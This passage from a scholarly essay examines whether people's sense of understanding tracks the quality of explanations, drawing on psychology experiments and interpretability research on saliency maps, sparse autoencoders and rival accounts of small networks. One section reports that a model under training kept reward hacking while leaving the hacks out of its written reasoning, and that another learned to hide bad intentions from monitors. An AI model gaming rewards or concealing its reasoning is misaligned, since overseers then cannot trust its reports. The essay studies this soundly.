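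These experiments support a weaker conclusion than Trout's. He denies that the sense of understanding is even positively correlated with accuracy, but people in the study of odds, though far too confident, were right more often when they were more confident. The questions were about facts, and Trout offers no direct evidence that explanations work the same way. He argues only that there is no reason to expect a difference.

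Applicants' satisfaction can be weak but useful evidence that an explanation is faithful, but it can lose that value when explanations are rewritten to satisfy them. Suppose half of the bank's letters are faithful, and applicants find 90% of the faithful letters and 60% of the unfaithful ones convincing. Of 100 letters, 45 are faithful and convincing and 30 are unfaithful and convincing, so a convincing letter has a 60% chance of being faithful, up from 50%. If the bank then rewrites every letter until applicants find it convincing, without making any more of them faithful, the figure falls back to 50% and satisfaction is no longer evidence of faithfulness. Judging an explanation therefore requires knowing how it was produced as well as whether readers find it convincing.

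In *Discussion note* (2004), de Regt replies to Trout by defending a pragmatic conception of understanding. On this view, understanding is a skill that people may lack even if they feel that they understand.

### Zippers and locks

Rozenblit and Keil's *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002) reports the best-known experiments on the gap between feeling that you understand something and being able to explain it. In the first of twelve studies, sixteen Yale graduate students rated how well they understood 48 things, including zippers, cylinder locks and flush toilets. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of them work and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock, and finally they read an expert's description. Their ratings of their original understanding fell as they went along.

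The sample was tiny, but the effect also appeared in larger groups and among students at a less selective university. Rozenblit and Keil then repeated the procedure with other kinds of knowledge. Ratings fell much less when people had to name the capitals of countries, and hardly at all when they had to describe how to bake cookies or retell the plot of a film. So people are especially prone to overestimate their knowledge of how things work. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that this is partly because people can see the parts of a device and think they already know what they would have to look at it to find out.

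Because participants rate their own understanding, a drop in their ratings might reflect a general loss of confidence. In three experiments, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad Effects of Shallow Understanding* that people who tried to explain how a zipper works also lowered their rating of how well they understood how snow forms. The procedure therefore shows that explaining makes people more modest, but it does not measure precisely how much they had overestimated their understanding of zippers. To measure that, an experimenter has to compare the first rating with success at a task, such as repairing a zipper.

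Explanations of AI produce a similar effect. For *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues showed people with no technical background how much each input had contributed to individual predictions, and let them form an idea of the whole model. In a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants thought they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that the same illusion affects scientific thinking, though Keil's experiments were on ordinary people.

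### The appeal of a single cause

People may also be satisfied by the wrong features of an explanation. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo described an alien with two symptoms. One disease would cause both, while two others would each cause one. Participants chose an explanation, and in some conditions they learned how common each disease was.

Suppose that among 1,000 aliens, 10 have the first disease and 200 have each of the others. If the other two diseases occur independently, 40 aliens have both (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000), so two diseases are a more probable explanation than one. Lombrozo found that people need disproportionately strong probabilistic evidence before they prefer the explanation with more causes. People who chose a simple but improbable explanation afterwards tended to overestimate how common its disease was.

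However, people stopped preferring the simpler explanation when the information they had about probability clearly favoured two diseases. They therefore seem to use simplicity as a substitute for probabilities they don't have or can't easily calculate, and this may often be sensible. The experiments can't show whether it is sensible in general, because the diseases and their frequencies were invented.

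In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2024) used three studies with 982 people in total to identify one source of the error. People tended to ignore the causes that each explanation implies are absent, and did so less when the researchers made those causes more prominent. Suppose A, B and C are independent causes, where A has a probability of 0.5 and B and C have 0.6 each. Someone who ignores absent causes when comparing "A" with "B and C" compares 0.5 with 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and chooses A. But the probability of A without B or C is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, while the probability of B and C without A is 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, so "B and C" is the more likely explanation.

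The preference for simplicity may not extend to ordinary explanations. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, Zemla and colleagues found that people thought explanations with several causes were better than simpler ones. These were explanations of real events and phenomena, so they also differed in other ways, such as how much information they gave. Together, the studies show that people's satisfaction depends on features whose connection to the truth varies from case to case, though not that people are always too fond of simplicity.

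### Clear models and unnoticed errors

Judgements of plausibility and understanding are still only opinions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured what people could do, using four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two or eight inputs, and its weights were either visible or hidden in a black box. A further group had no model. All the models gave practically the same predictions, so any differences in behaviour among people who had a model came from how the researchers presented it.

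For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best, so it was the most simulatable. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who were given a black-box model.

The model overpriced some apartments with unusual features, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, because it counted every bathroom at full value. The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's weights corrected such mistakes less than people who could not, even though the weights were what they needed to find the cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload.

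Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that being able to predict the model's output did not help these people notice its errors on this task. Most were online workers who had no particular knowledge of New York property and saw each apartment briefly. The result doesn't show that an engineer with a few hours to study the model would do worse if shown its weights. The doctors who noticed that the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective had both medical knowledge and time.

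Later work suggests that explanations don't reliably improve decisions. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found no significant difference in joint human-AI performance between experiments with explanations and those without. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that participants overestimated how often language models' answers were right when the answers came with explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence, which participants could not otherwise see.

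### Maps that survive the loss of the model

Many researchers, too, were satisfied for several years by saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested these maps without relying on people's opinions of them. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

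Some maps did change, including those that measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Others, including a popular method called guided backpropagation, still outlined the bird or the dog after the upper layers had become random. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. Some methods again produced much the same maps as they did for networks trained on the correct labels. The researchers compared these methods to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. People find such outlines convincing because they already know where the objects in the picture are.

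This test can show that a map is insensitive to the model, but passing it doesn't make a map faithful. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2023) showed that maps containing no information can pass easily. It also found that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the activity below intact, so even a faithful map need not change completely. These findings weaken the test as a way of ranking methods, but they don't justify inferring that an explanation is correct because its picture is convincing. Hu and colleagues still cite the original result in 2026 as evidence that compelling pictures may have little to do with a network's computation.

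In 2025, Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to a newer method, sparse autoencoders, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used the method on language models with random weights, had a second language model describe each feature, and scored how well the descriptions predicted when the feature was active. Features from random and trained models received similar scores. The descriptions may well be accurate, because a random network still passes on some of the structure in its input text. But a high score can't show that the model learned the feature.

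*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) exposed a related problem in the language model BERT. Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by collecting the sentences that activate it most strongly and looking for a shared pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with four collections of text. They found that a neuron's top sentences often shared a clear pattern within one collection but a different, equally clear pattern in another. A researcher who used only one collection would have had a satisfying explanation and no reason to doubt it.

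They attribute the illusion partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of possible sentences. Their experiment shows that a pattern among the strongest examples is not enough to establish a neuron's role, but it doesn't show that neurons have no definite roles, or that a description based on more varied text would fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it alongside two studies from 2024 as a reason for better criteria, since a plausible explanation can turn out to be incomplete or entirely confabulated. One of those studies, by Makelov and colleagues, found that interventions can also create an illusion. Changing a pattern of activity sometimes altered the output as predicted, but only because the change activated a pathway that the network did not normally use.

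### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text tends to be very plausible, and people often read it as an explanation of the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this text during training. Reward hacking is when a model gets a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that only passes the tests.

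According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the training run. Features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

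The last two percentages are shares of the hacks, not counts. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the associated features did, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better, when it was probably behaving worse.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. But it was a small run, not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment. The figures also depend on how well Google could detect hacks that the model didn't mention. OpenAI researchers had found a similar pattern in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, where penalising a model for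 bad intentions in its written reasoning taught it to hide them.

No one rated how satisfying the reasoning was in Google's training run, so the run is not direct evidence about plausibility. But it resembles the bank that rewrites its letters until they convince people. The training acted directly on the model's stated reasoning, which improved without a matching improvement in what it described. Training a model on people's approval of its explanations would risk the same result.

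### Success at a task

Pragmatists can accept nearly all of this evidence. Their best reply is that De Regt, Nyrup and Robinson, and Watson and Floridi all look at what the listener can do, not at how the listener feels. By this standard, a student at Yale who could not say how a lock works did not understand it, however confident they had been. The apartment experiment also supports the pragmatists' view that an explanation can be good for some purposes and not for others, because seeing the model's weights helped people predict its output but made it harder for them to correct its mistakes.

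But people can also succeed at a task because of a false explanation, as the officers did when they rechecked the files of self-employed applicants. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of its input as the basis for each answer. When the answer is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. If the answers are yes or no and 80 out of 100 are correct, a user who accepts the answers with highlighted words and reverses the others will be right all 100 times, even though the highlighting misrepresents how the system reached its answers.

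A pragmatist could say that the highlighting is a useful warning but not an explanation. Van Fraassen can say this consistently because he requires an answer to be true. Someone who judges explanations only by success would find it harder to say, unless they measured success on a task that the highlighting would not help with, such as predicting what the model would do if a highlighted word were missing.

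An experiment to decide between the views therefore has to include several tasks and vary how satisfying an explanation is independently of whether it is correct. The bank could run one with its loan officers. Suppose everyone in its practice files earns 40,000, and people who live north of the river have missed at most one payment, while those who live south of it have missed two. Half of the officers learn the true formula, and the other half learn the false explanation that the network approves people who live in the north. Within each half, some officers get a polished, friendly version and others get a plain one. Before starting the tasks, all of them rate how well they understand the network.

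| Applicant earning 40,000 | What the network does | What the false explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| North, one missed payment | Approves (score 5) | Approves |
| South, two missed payments | Refuses (score 2) | Refuses |
| North, two missed payments | Refuses (score 2) | Approves |
| South, no missed payments | Approves (score 8) | Refuses |

The first two rows are like the practice files, and both explanations predict them correctly. The last two require an officer to know what the decision depends on. An officer also needs to know this to advise a refused applicant, who might otherwise move house to get a loan.

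If satisfaction is good evidence of quality, officers who give higher ratings should do better on the last two rows. If Trout is right, the polished versions will raise the ratings without improving the predictions. The bank should also add a group whose explanations are repeatedly revised to get higher ratings, to test whether the ratings then lose any value they had as evidence.

To separate the pragmatists from those who require correct causes, the bank would have to study officers who handle only applicants like those in the first two rows. Suppose these officers make fewer mistakes with the false explanation than with the formula because it is easier to remember. A pragmatist who asks only for success has to call it the better explanation for them, while Craver would call it a bad but useful explanation. The experiment could show that such cases exist and how common they are, but the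 two sides could agree on every result and still disagree about what to call the explanation. They would disagree less with each task the bank added, because an explanation that was right about every change to the applicants and the network's internal parts would be a correct causal account.

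## Whether one system can have several conflicting explanations

A single network may have several explanations that all predict its behaviour. If two accounts of the loan network contradict each other, at least one is false, so they cannot both be good when judged by correctness. Both could still be good when judged by virtues such as simplicity, or by their usefulness to different people. Experiments on small networks show how often researchers face such conflicts.

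### Different explanations and conflicting ones

Several explanations of one network can usually all be true, because they answer different questions or describe the network in different amounts of detail. For example, the applicant hears about the second missed payment, a regulator gets the formula, and an engineer learns how activity passes through the network's layers.

Explanations conflict when they answer the same question at the same level of detail and cannot all be true. In an earlier example, two explanations conflicted over whether a component deducts 3 points for each missed payment or a flat 6 points from anyone who has missed two or more. Testing the component on an applicant with four missed payments can show which is correct.

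Other pairs are harder to classify. With income i (in tens of thousands) and m missed payments, the formula 2i − 3m always gives the same score as

2(i + m) − 5m

One researcher might say that the network weighs income and missed payments separately. Another might say that it adds them together, doubles the total and then subtracts 5 points per missed payment. The two researchers would predict the same score for every applicant, and it is not obvious whether they disagree about how the network works.

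### How a network combines two shuffles

The best-documented conflict between explanations is about networks that learn to combine permutations, such as shuffles of five cards. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call a collection of operations like this a group, and combining them group multiplication.

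Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network does this with matrices (square tables of numbers). It turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices to get the matrix of the combined shuffle, and compares the result with each of the 120 possible answers. For the kind of matrix their main network relied on most, the comparison gives one less than the number of cards that the combined shuffle and the possible answer send to the same place. The right answer therefore gets 4, and no other answer gets more than 2, because two different shuffles can agree on at most three of the five cards.

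As evidence, they showed that two patterns the theory predicts accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. They also found that the network did worse than random guessing when they removed the part of the hidden layer's activity that corresponded to the matrix product. Removing the parts that corresponded to the two separate inputs didn't change its performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. On their account, the hidden nodes test where single cards end up. One node might test whether the card in fifth place ends up in first place. It gives the opening shuffle a number for where it sends the fifth card, and the closing shuffle a number for which place it fills first place from:

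| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening shuffle sends the fifth card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Closing shuffle fills first place from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers add up to zero exactly when the two places match, which is when the fifth card ends up first. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they identify any shuffle. The shuffles that send the fifth card to the same place form a coset, and the node treats them alike. In 228 networks trained on five or six cards, Stander and colleagues found at least some grouping by cosets in more than 99% of the hidden nodes.

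Stander and colleagues argued that the coset account also explains most of the evidence for the matrix account. Counting the tests on which a possible answer agrees with the right one amounts to counting correctly placed cards, and the matrix comparison gives that count minus one, so the outputs cannot show which account is right. But they found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in a simple case where each matrix is a single number. They also replaced the function that turns negative sums into zero with one that makes them positive. The networks remained 100% accurate, and their loss, a measure of error, fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts an improvement, while the matrix account gives no reason to expect one. In the coset account, any sum other than zero means that the card ended up elsewhere, and the original function discards half of those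 sums.

The two accounts are also not the same explanation in different terms. Shuffles of five cards have 156 subgroups, each giving a way to sort the shuffles into cosets, but only seven basic kinds of matrix, so the two don't match one to one. The accounts also disagree about whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices, and they can't both be right about that.

### Comparing the accounts by proof

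In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both groups had described individual nodes correctly but had overlooked how the nodes work together. On their account, the network has learned a set of points, and the matrix for each shuffle moves these points among themselves. The most common kind of matrix has five points, which move just as the five cards do. Each pair of points has one or more nodes of its own. The weights of such a node come from matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, and are the same for all the shuffles in a coset, as Stander and colleagues had noticed. Wu and colleagues prove that any node with both properties fits their description.

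Their account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The common kind needs at least 25 nodes and the rare kind 100.

The researchers compared the accounts by turning each into a compact proof of a network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the others. It then works out how much the real network could differ from the ideal one. If the right answer leads by 10 points and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must also be right. If the difference could reduce the lead by 12, the program cannot guarantee that the real network is right on that input.

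Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. Testing every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. The proofs based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. This average is misleading because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. In 45 of the networks, the researchers found specific ways the weights departed from their account. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

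A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an account, because someone has to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about the coset account may have been too pessimistic. They have better evidence that the earlier experiments were not decisive. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account cannot fit, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

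This case supports judging explanations by their correctness. Both accounts were useful and fairly simple, but accepting both would have meant missing the structure that connects them. However, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, so the dispute remains unsettled for the rest.

### Counting the explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched systematically for conflicting explanations. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three nodes to compute whether exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to do this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking whether either input is 1 while the other is 0. The network is small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

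They counted two explanations as incompatible if they had the same aim and simplified the network in the same way, but named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. In one search, they started from circuits and found 85 that gave every right answer on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of their nodes as logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In another search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activity between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test, in 159 places in total.

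As the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

These totals exaggerate the amount of conflict. The circuits only had to give the right answers, not respond to damage as the whole network does. In the earlier network with a backup, where A normally deducts the 3 points and B does so only when A is off, either part alone passes this weaker test. Two explanations that put the same algorithm in different places can also both be true, if the network contains two copies of it. But neither objection accounts for the finding that two different algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly in one network.

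Méloux and colleagues tested whether the problem disappears in more realistic conditions. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Translations that do the calculation themselves

In causal abstraction, a complicated translation from the network to the explanation can do much of the calculation itself, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how serious this problem is. If researchers may use any reversible translation of each layer, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

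- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.

Suppose a bank's network has memorised the decisions for all 4,221 possible applicants and never calculates a penalty for missed payments. Its activity still differs for every applicant, so a complicated enough translation can identify each one and compute the penalty itself. When a researcher swaps in another applicant's penalty, the translation can produce a pattern of activity that leads to the decision the formula gives, so the formula passes every test even though the network does not use it.

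Sutter and colleagues also showed that such translations can be learned in practice. They had language models complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and compared the models with an algorithm that checks which of the two people is giving something away and then names the other. With a complicated translation, the algorithm fitted the models almost perfectly even when they had random weights and could not do the task. With a linear translation, which can only form weighted sums of the activity, the fit was good only late in training and roughly followed how well the models did the task.

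They are inclined to prefer linear translations for this reason, but say they cannot justify the preference formally, and other research suggests that networks store some information in ways a linear translation would miss. Testing on new cases offers some protection, since the complicated translation failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the sentences used to learn it. A guarantee that some translation exists therefore does not ensure that the one found will keep working on new cases.

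### The parts that an explanation refers to

Explanations can also differ in how they divide a network into units. Some researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary would find the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They tested whether sparse autoencoders find such units, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for a larger model.

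Researchers first moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features helped the smaller dictionaries reproduce the network's activity more accurately, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. Others overlapped with features already there.

Researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary to find out whether those features can be divided. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked out that feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the features, so the division was far from exact.

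Leask and colleagues attribute the combined features to the pressure on a dictionary to use as few features as possible at once. A dictionary with separate features for three colours and three shapes needs two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with a feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one. The two descriptions are compatible, since a blue square is both blue and square. They conflict only if someone also claims that "blue square" is one of the units the network really uses. Hu and colleagues cite this study when they call such features underdetermined as mechanisms, meaning that the evidence does not single out one set.

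### When two explanations are the same

Counting conflicting explanations requires a way to tell when two explanations differ only in wording. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

Their test compares two networks without first explaining either. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then checks whether each variant's internal activity is more like its original's or the other network's. The score is 0 if the variants are always closer to their originals, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, as expected if the two networks shared an explanation.

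Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-built algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of these sort the list and two look for duplicates. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the duplicate-finding ones. They then compared the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found a different circuit in each family. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

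The test has not yet been used to decide between rival explanations of one network. It also measures similarity by linear translation, so it depends on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues could not justify. But its principle helps in comparing the two versions of the loan formula. Suppose a researcher raises the refused applicant's total, i + m, from 6 to 7 while keeping the missed payments at 2. The version that uses the total predicts a score of 14 − 10 = 4. In the other version, the same change raises the income from 40,000 to 50,000, and the score is 10 − 6 = 4. If a linear translation can find income and missed payments in a network, one can also find their total, so the explanations are equivalent. But if each quantity must have its own node, a network with a node for income and none for the total fits only one of them. Whether two explanations conflict can therefore depend on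 which translations researchers allow.

Philosophers of science call a more general form of this problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. In the contrastive form that Méloux and colleagues discuss, the evidence fits two or more theories equally well. Their example is classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian version that make the same predictions but seem to describe different underlying things. The right experiment can break some ties, as with the flat deduction of 6 points, but no possible experiment could break others.

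Neural networks are unusual because researchers can read every weight and repeat any intervention. If several explanations of a small network still fit equally well after every test, the reason is that researchers have not agreed on what it takes for a network to follow an algorithm, not that they lack data. Nobody can run every test on a large network, so several explanations may fit the results equally well even if some untried experiment would distinguish them.

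### Constraints, plurality and use

One response is to make the tests stricter, for example by requiring an explanation to account for the effects of damage, use a simple translation and work on new inputs. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone is enough, and ask why a completely different explanation should be rejected for needing one more node. They suggest accounting for all of a network's states, including those an explanation leaves out, or combining several independent kinds of evidence. The best support for stricter tests would come from repeating their count under those tests and finding that all the remaining explanations were equivalent. The shuffling networks already provide some support, since a more detailed account included what was right in both of its rivals.

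Another response is to accept several explanations. The results on sparse autoencoders support this for the units used to describe a network, and Hu and colleagues cite studies in which an algorithm stayed much the same across models while the parts carrying it out differed. Accepting explanations that contradict each other is harder to justify. It would be more reasonable if, after the strictest tests, non-equivalent explanations still predicted the same result for every intervention. Even then, someone like Craver could say that only one of them describes what the network does, and that nobody can find out which.

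The remaining response is to judge explanations by their use. Leask and colleagues recommend this for sparse autoencoders, advising researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that works best for their task. Makelov and colleagues criticised another group's method for creating illusions. According to Méloux and colleagues, that group gave a similar defence, saying that the method's explanations still allow people to predict and control the model. This response would gain support if rival explanations kept doing equally well when put to new uses.

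It would lose support if they led to different results, which can happen in the network with a backup. Suppose one engineer thinks A deducts the points for a missed payment, and another thinks A and B can both do it. Their explanations are equally good for predicting decisions. But if the bank decides to stop penalising missed payments, the engineer who knows only about A will remove A, and B will still deduct 3 points.
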